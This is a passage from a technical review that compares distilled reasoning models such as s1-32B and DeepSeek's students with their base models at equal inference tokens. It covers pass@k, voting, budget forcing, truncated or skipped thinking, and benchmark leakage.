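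The other two zero-RL models write long answers, which complicates the paper's main claim that distillation beats zero-RL. On AIME 2024, the student led DAPO-32B by 10.6 points with 77% more tokens, and ORZ-32B by 19.3 points with 37% more. In both cases, the extra tokens are too few for the zero-RL model to write a second answer, so voting could not have closed these gaps, but either zero-RL model might have done better with longer traces. On MATH-500, the student scored 93.8% and ORZ-32B 90.7%, with answers of almost equal length (4,239 and 4,230 tokens).

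Hu and colleagues attribute the student's success to the way it reasons, in particular its tendency to try other approaches and express doubt about its own steps. To test this, they blocked words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively" from its output. Its score fell from 61.2% to 50.3% on AIME 2024 and from 34.6% to 26.4% on HMMT. The student sometimes expressed the same doubts in Chinese despite the restriction. Hu and colleagues did not report how long the restricted answers were, so the lower scores could partly reflect shorter traces.

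### The settings for the base model

A base model's performance is sensitive to the prompt. Hu and colleagues ran the student with the prompt template from training, which tells the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. They gave the base model only the problem because it did better that way. They also tried a lower temperature, which makes sampling less random. The base model's single-answer scores, in percent, were as follows.

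| Base model setting | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No template, temperature 1 | 16.8 | 8.3 | 1.9 | 34.9 | 70.1 |
| No template, temperature 0.6 | 20.1 | 9.8 | 2.3 | 41.1 | 75.2 |
| General chat template, temperature 1 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 34.9 | 46.8 |
| The student's template, temperature 1 | 5.8 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 32.3 | 41.7 |

Using the student's template for both models would have raised the reported gain on AIME 2024 from 44.4 to 55.4 points, but only because that prompt doesn't suit the base model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in two 7B base models from the Qwen2.5 series, whose MATH-500 scores dropped sharply with the official chat template.

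The base model did better at a temperature of 0.6, gaining 3.3 points on AIME 2024 and about 5 on MATH-500, while the student's scores changed by less than 2 points on every test. The paper doesn't report pass@8 at this temperature, so the ceilings can't be recalculated. If answer lengths stayed the same, the base model's pass@8 would need to rise from 27.9% to about 34% on AIME 2025, and from 10.0% to about 17% on HMMT, before it could match the student at equal tokens. Increases of that size seem unlikely, because a lower temperature makes the samples more alike, which tends to hold pass@8 down.

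The choice of a raw checkpoint probably matters more. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that the smaller Qwen2.5-7B scores 3.3% on AIME 2024 as a raw checkpoint and 12.3% after instruction tuning. On AIME 2025, the scores are 0.0% and 7.3%. If the 32B models differ in the same direction, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct would be a stronger baseline than the student's actual base model. The ceilings compare the student with the checkpoint it came from, which is the right comparison for judging the training. Someone deciding which model to use would also want the instruction-tuned version tested.

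### Leaked problems and practice on past papers

Qwen2.5's training data may include some of the AIME 2024 problems. *Seirênes* (2026) points out that the model came out in September 2024, seven months after that exam. AIME 2025 and the HMMT round both took place in February 2025, too late to be in the training data.

Wu and colleagues looked for leaked problems by giving a model the first 60% of a problem's text and checking whether it could supply the rest word for word. Qwen2.5-7B completed 13.3% of the AIME 2024 problems (4 of 30), 21.2% of MATH-500, and none of the AIME 2025 problems. Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8% of MATH-500 and none of the problems from either AIME. They did not report this test for the 32B model, but it belongs to the same series as Qwen2.5-7B and probably learned from similar data.

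The test can give false alarms when little of the problem is missing. Given 80% of the text, Qwen2.5-7B completed 3 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems exactly, although it can't have seen the contest. Llama-3.1-8B also completed three. The endings of contest problems are often easy to guess, so exact completion from 60% of the text is better evidence. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026), which examines these false alarms, uses AIME 2025 as a set of problems that the Qwen2.5 models can't have memorised. But it notes that the contest-tracking project *MathArena* (2025) found similar versions of several AIME 2025 problems online from before the contest. According to *MathArena*, these were mostly easier problems and did not affect the overall results.

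Leakage could favour either model. The student started from the base model's weights, so it could have kept whatever the base model had memorised. A partly memorised answer might also appear in one of the base model's 12 samples, which would raise its pass@k. Both models did worse on the newer AIME, with the base model falling from 16.8% to 8.3% and the student from 61.2% to 50.0%. *MathArena* found that many models score 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than on AIME 2025 and gives leakage as a suspected cause, though a difference in difficulty could contribute. AIME 2024 is also the only contest on which the ceiling comes close to the student's score. The checkpoint can't have seen the two contests that gave a clear result.

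All the student's training problems came from earlier AIME papers, which gave it a further advantage. Its training covered the contest's style, its typical subjects and its rule that every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Some of the gain on the two AIME tests may come from this familiarity rather than from the long traces. But HMMT is a different contest, and the student's margin over the ceiling is widest there. The student also improved outside mathematics, from 34.9% to 60.0% on GPQA Diamond and from 52.3% to 75.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning. These gains make it unlikely that the student learned only the habits of one contest, but they compare single answers of very different lengths, and the paper does not show how much of the improvement would remain at equal tokens.

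The exact margins are uncertain because each contest has only 30 problems. The student's AIME 2025 score is also 50.0% in the paper's main table but 52.9% in a second table, and the calculation above uses the lower figure. The student's lead over the tighter ceiling is between two and three problems on AIME 2025 and about four on HMMT.

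## DeepSeek's distilled 7B model and its base over many samples

On two of three contests, the base model of the 920-trace student could not match the student when given as many tokens as one student answer uses. The base model may be unable to find the missing solutions, or it may only need more samples. To distinguish these possibilities, Yue and colleagues drew up to 1,024 answers per problem and counted the problems that each model solved at least once.

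The study mostly concerns reinforcement learning, but one experiment tests distillation using four models with 7 billion parameters. The base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, is specialised in mathematics. The other three derive from it: its instruction-tuned version, DeepSeek's distilled 7B model, and Oat-Zero, which another group trained by reinforcement learning. The study's standard settings were a temperature of 0.6, a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer and a prompt without worked examples.

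The student's pass@k curve was well above the base model's at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation gives a student new ways of reasoning from its teacher, so it can solve problems the base model can't. They present the result as a plot and don't quote any scores.

The models trained by reinforcement learning behaved differently from the distilled model. On a test set of olympiad problems, reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose base model, from 10.2% to 28.3%, but lowered its pass@256 from 69.1% to 63.9%. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A version trained by reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

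### The token ratio as a shift of the curve

The curves compare the models at equal k, but the student's answers are many times longer than the base model's. If they are r times as long, a comparison at equal tokens should compare the student's pass@k with the base model's pass@(rk). On the logarithmic horizontal axis that pass@k plots usually have, this shifts the base model's curve left by log r, since log(rk) = log k + log r.

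For a ratio of 14, about what the 920-trace student had on AIME 2025, the shift is 3.8 doublings. The student keeps its lead if the base model needs more than 14 times as many samples to reach the same score. A large vertical gap between the curves doesn't guarantee this, because a steep base curve gains a lot from the shift. Between one and eight samples on AIME 2024, the raw Qwen2.5-32B gained 10 points per doubling, and at that slope the shift would add 38 points. Correcting for tokens therefore matters most at small k, and little at large k if the base model has really stopped improving.

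On a single problem, k drops out of the comparison. If the student solves the problem with probability p_S per answer and the base model with probability p_B, they fail k and rk times in a row with probabilities (1 − p_S)^k and (1 − p_B)^(rk). The student is ahead if the first is smaller, which reduces to

p_S > 1 − (1 − p_B)^r

The right-hand side is the base model's pass@r. If the base model solves a problem once in 256 attempts and r = 14, the student has to solve it more than 5.3% of the time to do better at equal tokens. A student that solves it 4% of the time does worse, even though each of its answers is ten times as likely to be correct.

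If p_B is exactly zero, a student that ever solves the problem is ahead at any token ratio. The claim that students go beyond the base model's reach is about such problems, but no finite number of samples can show that p_B is zero. After 256 failures in a row, the 95% upper confidence limit on a model's success rate is still 1.2%. At that rate, at least one of 14 samples would be correct 15% of the time.

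The prompt can shift the curve too. When the single-answer success rate p is small, pass@k is close to 1 − e^(−pk), so halving p has the same effect as halving the number of samples. Yue and colleagues gave their base models the same prompt as the trained models, and report that the base models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical answers. With the raw Qwen2.5-32B, using the student's template cut single-answer accuracy on AIME 2024 from 16.8% to 5.8%. On hard problems, that is like halving the number of samples about one and a half times. The length limit can lower the student's curve instead. The 920-trace student averaged almost 14,000 tokens on AIME 2024, and if DeepSeek's 7B student writes as much, a limit of 16,384 would cut off many of its answers.

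Reinforcement learning can also make answers longer, but it doesn't always. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) found no substantial difference in length between two small Qwen models and their versions trained by reinforcement learning, one of which was a 1.5B Oat-Zero. If the 7B Oat-Zero behaves the same way, it uses about as many tokens as its base model at equal k. Comparing it with the student at equal k then favors the student, which probably used more than ten times as many tokens as the base model.

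### Scores at 256 and 512 samples

Kim and colleagues repeated the distillation comparison with a smaller pair, the raw Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and DeepSeek's distilled version of it, and reported some of the scores. On AIME 2025, the distilled model's pass@256 was 70.0% (21 problems) and the base model's was 56.7% (17 problems). With 512 samples per problem, the base model still solved only 17.

These figures settle the equal-compute comparison if the student's answers use up to twice as many tokens as the base model's. Kim and colleagues don't report the student's answer length, but a ratio of about 14 is more likely. At that ratio, the student's 256 answers would use as many tokens as about 3,600 base answers, seven times the number Kim and colleagues sampled.

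The base model might solve four more problems with the other 3,100 samples. Suppose it had a 1 in 8,000 chance per sample of solving each of the 13 problems it had not solved. It would then solve about four of them in the remaining samples. It would also have a 44% chance of solving none of the 13 in the first 512 samples, so the flat stretch from 256 to 512 is weak evidence that the curve has reached its limit.

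Such a late recovery would be weak evidence about reasoning, however, because an AIME problem has only 1,000 possible answers, and 3,600 blind guesses would include the right one 97% of the time. A direct test of the claim needs problems whose answers are hard to guess and that the base model fails over a very large number of samples. *MATH-Beyond* (2026) partly meets this need with a benchmark of school-level problems selected to be too hard for common open models of up to 8 billion parameters, even with large sampling budgets. Two 1.5B models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning did poorly on it with 1,024 attempts per problem.

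DeepSeek reported that its distilled 7B student scored 83.3% on AIME 2024, or 25 problems, by a vote over 64 answers. At a token ratio of 14, those 64 answers use as many tokens as 896 base answers. Yue and colleagues drew 1,024 answers per problem on the same test, and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 problems. The student thus solved two more problems with slightly fewer tokens, even though the answer key was used to pick out Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers and the student relied on a vote. But the student's actual base model is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has had more mathematical training and might solve more than 23. The claim by Yue and colleagues may well hold after correcting for tokens, but their experiment doesn't establish this.

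The case against majority voting is clearer. On MATH-500, Kim and colleagues measured 60.6% for a single answer from the 1.5B base model and 72.0% for a majority vote over 256 answers. DeepSeek reported 83.9% for one answer from the student. The vote would use the same compute as one student answer only if that answer were 256 times as long as a base answer. The real ratio is plausibly far lower, so the vote used more compute and still scored 11.9 points lower. Voting achieves about half of the student's 23.3-point gain over a single base answer. The two groups used different prompts and settings, which could move these figures by a few points but is unlikely to close the gap.

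The order reverses when each attempt is checked against the answer key. The base model solved 97.2% of MATH-500 problems at least once in 256 attempts, but on more than a quarter of those problems, the right answer didn't win the vote.

### Which traces raise the curve

Kim and colleagues define accuracy as the average chance that one answer is right, and capability as whether the model can realistically produce a right answer, which they measure by pass@256. The two can move in opposite directions. In their example, one model solves two problems with probability 0.9 and a third with probability 0.003, while another solves each of the three with probability 0.5. The first model has higher accuracy, 60% against 50%, but it scores lower on pass@2, 66% against 75%, and on pass@256, about 85% against 100%.

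They wanted to know why distillation raises capability when reinforcement learning doesn't. A teacher's trace can contain facts and methods that are new to the student, and it also demonstrates a way of working. To separate the two, they trained a student of their own on problems that the base model could already solve:

1. The raw 1.5B base model answered each of 7,500 training problems 256 times, and Kim and colleagues discarded the problems it never got right.
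2. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, wrote eight answers to each remaining problem.
3. They fine-tuned the base model on up to four correct answers per problem.

DeepSeek's distilled 7B model scored 68% on MATH-500 with a single answer, compared with about 60% for its base model. But as the number of samples grew, the base model caught up and then overtook it. The same happened with a 3B model. Kim and colleagues conclude that learning to reason like the teacher makes a model more accurate, but that its capability improves only if it also gains new knowledge.

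If the student's answers are longer than the base model's, matching the token counts would weaken its position further, because the base curve would shift left and cross the student's at a smaller k. The student's 68% is also below the 72.0% that the base model reached by voting over 256 answers. That vote used far more samples than would match the compute of a single student answer, so the comparison isn't matched, but voting could plausibly recover much of the student's gain here.

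The two students also differed on hard problems. The base model solved 18 MATH-500 problems between one and four times in 256 attempts. Kim and colleagues' own student never solved seven of them, and DeepSeek's never solved two. A model that solves a problem twice in 256 attempts on average will fail all of the next 256 about 13% of the time, so two losses out of 18 are no sign of decline, but seven are more than chance would usually produce. In the next group, the 34 problems that the base model solved 5 to 16 times, ten moved to a lower group with Kim and colleagues' student and none with DeepSeek's.

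New knowledge is only one possible explanation. DeepSeek trained its model on 800,000 samples, while the other student was trained on at most about 29,000 traces, all on problems from one set, and had a different teacher. Any of these differences could have kept the other student's curve lower. A fair test would hold the number of traces and the teacher fixed and vary only whether the base model could already solve the problems.

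Another of their experiments is closer to distillation at equal length. When they fine-tuned the 1.5B base model on its own correct answers, its MATH-500 accuracy rose only from 62.6% to 63.4%. When they fine-tuned it on answers from its version trained by reinforcement learning, it reached 74.2%. That teacher's answers were no longer than the base model's, so the 11.6-point gain probably needs little correction for token use. Imitation can evidently help without making answers longer, although this teacher did not write the long traces that make students need more inference compute.

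### Phi-4-Mini before and after distillation

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning*, provide another pass@k comparison, on a Microsoft model from a different family. They started from Phi-4-Mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters and which they describe as a pretrained model, and trained it in four stages. The first stage used a very large set of traces, mostly from DeepSeek-R1, and the second used a smaller selection of harder problems. The third used pairs of right and wrong answers to make the model prefer the right ones, and the fourth was reinforcement learning. Single-answer accuracy rose at every stage.

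| Stage | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Mini | 10.0 | 71.8 | 36.9 |
| After the large trace set | 30.0 | 82.9 | 42.6 |
| After the selected traces | 43.3 | 89.3 | 48.3 |
| After preference training | 50.0 | 93.6 | 49.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 57.5 | 94.6 | 52.0 |

Xu and colleagues also plotted pass@k on AIME 2024 and found that it rose substantially after distillation. They take this as evidence that distillation extends what the model can solve, in agreement with Yue and colleagues. But they plotted the model after preference training, so the curve doesn't isolate the effect of the traces. Reinforcement learning then raised pass@k by about 7 points on average across the curve, whereas in Yue and colleagues' experiments it lowered pass@k at large k.

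This comparison is also at equal k. After the first stage, correct answers to the same problem ran from about 12,000 to 20,000 tokens. Xu and colleagues don't give the length of Phi-4-Mini's own answers. If it wrote about 1,000 tokens per answer, as the raw Qwen2.5-32B did on AIME, one student answer would use as many tokens as roughly 16 base answers, or four doublings. Phi-4-Mini would then have to gain 8.3 points per doubling with the answer key to match the 43.3% that the student reached from traces alone. Qwen2.5-32B gained 10.0 per doubling on AIME 2024 and 6.5 on AIME 2025, so we can't tell from the published figures which model would be ahead.

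Small trace sets instead made this model worse. Fine-tuning Phi-4-Mini on LIMO, a public set of fewer than a thousand examples, lowered its MATH-500 score from 71.8% to 57.8%, and a similar set called s1K lowered it to 47.0%. Its AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond scores also fell. These losses appear before any correction for tokens. Qwen2.5-32B had improved greatly with 920 traces, so the number of traces a model needs appears to depend on its size or earlier training.

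### Several attempts inside one answer

Pass@k counts each answer as one attempt, but a long answer may contain several. A distilled model might score higher because each attempt is better, or only because it makes more attempts per answer. *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to count the attempts inside a trace.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, reads the trace and turns it into a tree. The root is the original problem, each node is a partial result, and each branch ends in a leaf, which stands for one attempt. A new branch starts where the trace switches to a different approach. Gemini then lists the order in which the trace visits the nodes and labels each move as a calculation, a check of an earlier result, or a return to an earlier point to try something else.

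In Game of 24, a model given the numbers 3, 11, 11 and 12 might try (11 + 11) − 3 + 12 and get 31, try (11 + 11) + 12/3 and get 26, and then find (3 − 11/11) × 12 = 24. One of the three attempts is correct, so the trace's success rate is one third, even though its final answer is right. Zeng and colleagues average this rate over traces, so each trace counts equally, however many attempts it contains. They measure the variety of the attempts by the number of steps in the tree between one attempt and the next.

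When people checked the trees extracted from MATH-500 traces, about 80% were correct on the first extraction. On artificial Game of 24 traces with known structure, the method's estimates were off by an average of 0.62 for the number of attempts and 0.08 for the success rate.

Zeng and colleagues applied the method to DeepSeek's 14B and 32B students and to Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, which they call the base models. The students made more attempts than the base models, and their attempts were more varied. They also checked their work more and were more likely to continue after finding a correct solution. Their success rate per attempt was often lower, but on Game of 24 they still solved more puzzles because they made enough extra attempts to make up for it.

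The paper is inconsistent about MATH-500. It says in one passage that a student may do worse than its base model on this benchmark, but in the results caption that students score higher by making more attempts and more varied ones. DeepSeek reported MATH-500 scores of 93.9% and 94.3% for these two students, so a score below the base model's would be surprising.

Zeng and colleagues report two measures of how closely the 14B models resemble the teacher, R1, on a scale where 1 means identical. One compares the shapes of the trees, and the other compares how often each kind of move follows another.

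| Task | Measure | Base model and R1 | Student and R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Shape of the tree | 0.715 | 0.728 |
| MATH-500 | Sequence of moves | 0.771 | 0.878 |
| Game of 24 | Shape of the tree | 0.360 | 0.426 |
| Game of 24 | Sequence of moves | 0.873 | 0.905 |

On MATH-500, the distilled model picked up R1's checking and backtracking but still divided up problems much as its base model did. Distillation changed the reasoning tree more on Game of 24, as expected for a puzzle that rewards trying many combinations. Across five reasoning models, the success rate per attempt was by far the best predictor of correctness on MATH-500, while on Game of 24 the variety of attempts also mattered.

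A lower success rate doesn't necessarily mean worse attempts, because an approach dropped after a line or two is also a leaf and counts as a failure. A student that drops bad approaches early would have a lower rate than a model that continues with its first one, even if the student were just as good at carrying an approach through.

### How this resembles best-of-n

A model that makes several attempts within a single answer and returns one of them works much like best-of-n. Suppose a base model makes one attempt and is right half the time, while a student makes four independent attempts that are each right 30% of the time. At least one of the student's attempts is right with probability 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76, but the student still has to pick a right one. If it does so in 90% of the cases where one exists, it scores 68%, but if it does so in only 60% of them, it scores 46%, which is below the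 base model's 50%.

The student has to choose among its attempts without outside help, unlike in ordinary best-of-n, and checking them uses part of its token budget. On Game of 24 the choice is easy, because checking whether an expression equals 24 takes only arithmetic. A wrong solution to a competition problem may look as convincing as a right one, so extra attempts help less there unless the student can also judge them well.

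Attempts within a trace also aren't independent. In a later attempt, the model can reuse partial results and avoid an approach that has already failed, which it cannot do across separate samples. It can also repeat an early misreading of the problem that a fresh sample might avoid. Zeng and colleagues found traces in which the model repeated an earlier attempt, apparently without using its result.

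The base models did not get extra samples to match the students' longer answers, so the experiment can't show whether several attempts in one trace beat the same number of tokens used for separate answers. Game of 24 would be a good test of this because a short program can check any proposed expression. The base model could then use best-of-n without an answer key or a trained scorer, and its pass@k would be a score that a user could obtain in practice.

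## s1-32B: votes by the base against longer thinking by the student

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a base model the extra samples missing from Zeng and colleagues' experiment. It took a vote over up to 64 of the base model's answers and plotted the resulting scores beside those of the student trained from that model.

The base model was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is instruction-tuned, so the comparison avoids most of the formatting trouble that raw checkpoints have. The student, s1-32B, was trained on s1K, a set of 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Muennighoff and colleagues started with about 59,000 questions, removed those that the base model or its 7B version could solve, and picked from the rest across 50 subject areas, favouring long traces. Only 53.6% of the chosen traces end in a correct answer. Training on s1K made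 Phi-4-Mini worse but greatly improved the 32B model. The scores are in percent.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, instruction-tuned | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Student | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| Student with budget forcing | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

The last row comes from budget forcing, which appended "Wait" two, four or six times per problem. The gains levelled off at six, and forcing the model to continue too often can send it into loops.

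On AIME, the student solved 15 of the 30 problems without forcing and 17 with it. Two more problems are weak evidence that forcing helps. Muennighoff and colleagues also compared s1-32B with a student trained on all 59,000 questions. That student scored 3.3 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −13 to +20 points. Given how wide that interval is, the unforced student's 23-point lead over its base model is probably real, but the 6.7-point gain from forcing could be chance.

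### Where the budgets overlap

Muennighoff and colleagues drew 64 answers per problem from the base model at temperature 1 and took votes over 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 of them. They conclude that voting "cannot catch up" with the student. The student used an average of 7,320 thinking tokens to reach its best AIME score.

The votes are plotted without stated scores or token counts, but the answer lengths from the 920-trace experiment allow a rough conversion from votes to tokens. The raw Qwen2.5-32B wrote 1,148 tokens per answer on AIME 2024. If the instruction-tuned version writes about as much, the student's 7,320 tokens equal 6.4 answers, which falls between the votes over four and eight answers. A vote over 64 answers would use about 73,500 tokens, ten times the student's budget. If the base model's answers are twice as long, the budgets match at a vote over about three answers, still well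 within the range tested.

The comparison is therefore fair to the base model, and even favors it at the highest compute. To match the forced student, voting would have to solve 17 problems, while the base model solved 8 with a single answer. More votes help only where the right answer is already the most frequent one, as *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) also proves. Qwen's 72B math model gained nothing from 64 votes on the same contest. Both facts make the reported result plausible.

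### Sequential and parallel compute in the same model

Muennighoff and colleagues take the plot as support for the view that sequential thinking is in general more effective than parallel sampling because later steps can build on earlier ones. The plot can't establish this because the two models also have different weights. The student might win because of its training, even if voting were the better use of its tokens.

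Testing the general view requires using one model both ways, and *s1* does this with the student. It compares s1-32B, prompted to use up to 512 reasoning steps, with methods that combine 16 parallel traces. One of these methods is REBASE, a search in which a separate scoring model decides which partial solutions to continue. REBASE scaled better than both voting and sequential thinking. However, the token counts leave out the scoring model's compute, and 12 of the 30 sequential answers overran the context window, which sharply lowered the sequential score.

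Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, ran a cleaner test on three of DeepSeek's student models, which have 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They repeatedly appended "Wait" and measured accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks. In one case, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, voting over several independent traces scored up to 22% higher than one extended trace.

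Their explanation is that extra thinking spreads out the model's answers. In their toy model, an answer is a point on a line and gets a higher reward the closer it is to the best point. If the model's typical answer is at distance d from that point, spreading the answers out raises the average reward until the combined variance of answers and reward equals d², and lowers it after that. A model that is already close therefore has little to gain from more spread. In the 1.5B student, the measured variety of answers increased with each added "Wait", slowly at first and then steeply. But contest answers are either right or wrong, so the toy model is at best an analogy.

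*Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) also found limits to sequential scaling and turned to voting over 16 answers. It divided each answer's vote count by the logarithm of the length of the solutions that reached it. Under this rule, four votes from solutions of 1,500 tokens beat five from solutions of 12,000, because 4/ln(1,500) = 0.547 and 5/ln(12,000) = 0.532. The rule did significantly better than ordinary voting on AIME, which suggests that a reasoning model's shorter traces are more often right.

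The evidence against sequential thinking mostly concerns traces that experimenters stretched beyond their natural length, so it doesn't show that the student's natural traces are too long. The *s1* plot supports the claim that this student beats this base model's vote on AIME 2024 at equal tokens, which is narrower than the claim its paper makes.

### Cutting the student off

Another way to match the budgets is to shorten the student's answers. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) did this in *When More Thinking Hurts* with s1-32B and DeepSeek's 32B student on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025. They used budget forcing to hold each trace to a fixed length, then made the model answer. The table gives some of the accuracies they report, in percent.

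| Thinking tokens | DeepSeek's 32B student | s1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2 | 24.8 |
| 2,000 | 37.8 | 33.2 |
| 4,000 | 46.5 | 41.8 |
| 8,000 | 53.8 | 47.1 |
| 12,000 | 55.8 | 47.6 |
| 16,000 | 54.9 | 45.8 |

There are good reasons to doubt these scores, which would mean that a student cut off after 500 tokens keeps about half of its best accuracy. Zhou and colleagues sampled at temperature 0, which gives one fixed answer per problem, so every score should be a whole number of problems out of 60, but a score of 37.8% would be 22.7 problems. They also counted how often answers changed from right to wrong between a given budget and 16,000 tokens. This count should fall as the starting budget rises, because fewer changes remain to be counted, but it climbs from 31 to 83.

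The low-budget scores also conflict with those in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, for which Ma, He and colleagues (2025) cut off the same DeepSeek student at 2,000 tokens. A vote over many of its truncated answers scored 26.7% on AIME 2024 and 23.3% on AIME 2025, an average of 25.0%. Zhou and colleagues report 37.8% for a single answer.

With a limit of 1,200 tokens, the student did worse still. The vote scored 13.3% on AIME 2024, and the student solved only 23.3% of the problems at least once in probably dozens of attempts. In tests by Hu and colleagues, its raw base model did better with answers of about that length, scoring 16.8% with a single answer and solving 46.9% of the problems at least once in eight attempts. The base model is therefore a better choice than the truncated student for a user limited to short answers.

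### Why truncation understates the training

The training may still have taught the student something about short answers. The student learned from complete traces, which often restate the problem, try an approach and check it before giving a result. A limit of 1,200 tokens cuts this process off, and the student has to answer when it may have barely started on the problem. If the student writes as much on AIME as the 920-trace student did, the limit removes over 90% of an average trace. A student trained to answer within 1,200 tokens would have learned to start with the essential steps.

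Stating a token limit in the prompt doesn't help much. Muennighoff and colleagues tried this, but s1-32B couldn't count its tokens reliably and stayed within the limit in only 40% of the test runs.

An AIME 2024 problem that Ma and colleagues reproduce shows how much of a trace can be unnecessary. It gives two conditions,

log_x(y^x) = 10 and log_y(x^(4y)) = 10

and asks for xy. The conditions simplify to x·log_x(y) = 10 and 4y·log_y(x) = 10. Since the two logarithms are reciprocals, multiplying the equations gives 4xy = 100, so xy = 25. DeepSeek's student took 6,099 tokens. It reached 25 early on, tested it with x = y = 5, found that those values didn't satisfy the first condition, and began a long numerical search before returning to 25. When Ma and colleagues made it skip the trace, its answer took 373 tokens.

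### Skipping the thinking phase

Ma and colleagues made the student skip its trace and go straight to a written solution by filling the space reserved for thinking with a statement that the thinking was finished. They tested this mainly on DeepSeek's 32B student, with problems in mathematics, programming and formal proof.

Without a token limit, skipping the trace cut token use by half to four-fifths. It lowered single-answer accuracy in mathematics and programming, but the gap closed as the number of attempts grew. When token budgets were equal and small, skipping the trace usually scored higher than truncating it. With about 700 tokens per answer on AMC 2023, another school contest, skipping scored 51.3% and truncating scored 28.9%. At around 3,500 tokens, truncating scored higher with one attempt but lower with two or more.

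The next table compares the two modes at the same token limit per answer. "Any correct" counts a problem as solved if at least one of its answers is correct. All scores are in percent.

| Test | Token limit | Truncated, vote | Skipped, vote | Truncated, any correct | Skipped, any correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 1,800 | 26.7 | 36.7 | 50.0 | 63.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 3,500 | 43.3 | 46.7 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
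| AIME 2025 | 3,500 | 30.0 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 53.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 4,000 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 50.0 | 57.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 2,400 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 92.5 | 95.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 3,000 | 59.1 | 55.5 | 69.4 | 71.2 |

Skipping the trace always scores higher when the answer key is used to pick the answer, but its lead mostly shrinks or disappears under voting. On OlympiadBench, truncated thinking scores 3.6 points higher than skipping under voting, which contradicts Ma and colleagues' claim that skipping consistently gives the better trade-off on the mathematics benchmarks. They also tried using the student's own confidence to select a single answer. On AIME 2024 at 3,500 tokens, this reduced the score after skipping from 46.7% to 20.0%, so confidence is a poor substitute for a scoring model.

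Their budget matching favours skipping the trace. They measured the average length of the answers without a trace, then cut off the thinking mode slightly below that average. A model that skips its trace can write 500 tokens on an easy problem and 5,000 on a hard one, while the truncated model stops at the same point on both. Even so, a 10-point difference in the vote at 1,800 tokens on AIME 2024 suggests that truncation alone badly understates what this student can do in a short answer.

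Skipping the trace does not remove all the reasoning either. On the programming benchmark, it barely reduced the number of tokens, presumably because the student does some of the same work in its written solution.

Formal proof gives the clearest saving, because the proof checker Lean can verify attempts, which makes oracle selection possible in practice. On the MiniF2F benchmark, the student proved 34.8% of the statements with full traces, using about 744,000 tokens in total. When it skipped the trace and Lean selected a correct attempt, it proved 36.4% using about 190,000 tokens.

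Ma and colleagues emphasise latency, measured as the length of the longest parallel answer, rather than total tokens. On OlympiadBench, selecting among several answers without traces scored 55.8%, while a single full trace scored 54.1% and had nine times the latency. If there were 16 parallel answers, each a ninth as long as the full trace, they used 1.8 times as many tokens as the single trace.

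Ma and colleagues also ran Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned relative of the student's raw base model. On both AIME contests and in programming, the student stayed well ahead of it with or without a trace. On AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench, the instruction-tuned model closed the gap as the number of attempts grew. This comparison didn't give the two models equal numbers of tokens. On AIME, the student's answers without a trace appear to average around 3,500 tokens, which might be as many as the instruction-tuned model uses for three answers. The student's lead there seems too large for the instruction-tuned model to close with three attempts. If so, the training did more than lengthen the student's answers.

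### Two answers or one trace on grade-school problems

In *Test-Time Compute Games*, Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy and total tokens for ordinary and distilled models. They study the market for language models, where providers charge by the token and may profit from using more compute than users need. They tested nine instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models, with voting and best-of-n over 1 to 64 answers, and three of DeepSeek's students, with one trace per question. One test was GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems.

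They plot the accuracies and token counts, but their figures for a simulated auction contain enough to calculate one pair at nearly equal tokens. In this auction, perfect accuracy is worth $0.008 per question to the user. The user's net value is what the accuracy is worth minus the price, so

accuracy = (net value + price) / 0.008

The provider's cost is the price minus its profit. Dividing that cost by the cost per token gives the number of tokens. The cost per million tokens is $0.117 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and $0.14 for DeepSeek's 7B student. Amounts in the table are in thousandths of a dollar per question.

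| Model and method | Net value | Price | Profit | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, best of 2 | 7.1 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 93% | about 1,200 |
| DeepSeek's 7B student, one trace | 7.3 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 95% | about 1,290 |

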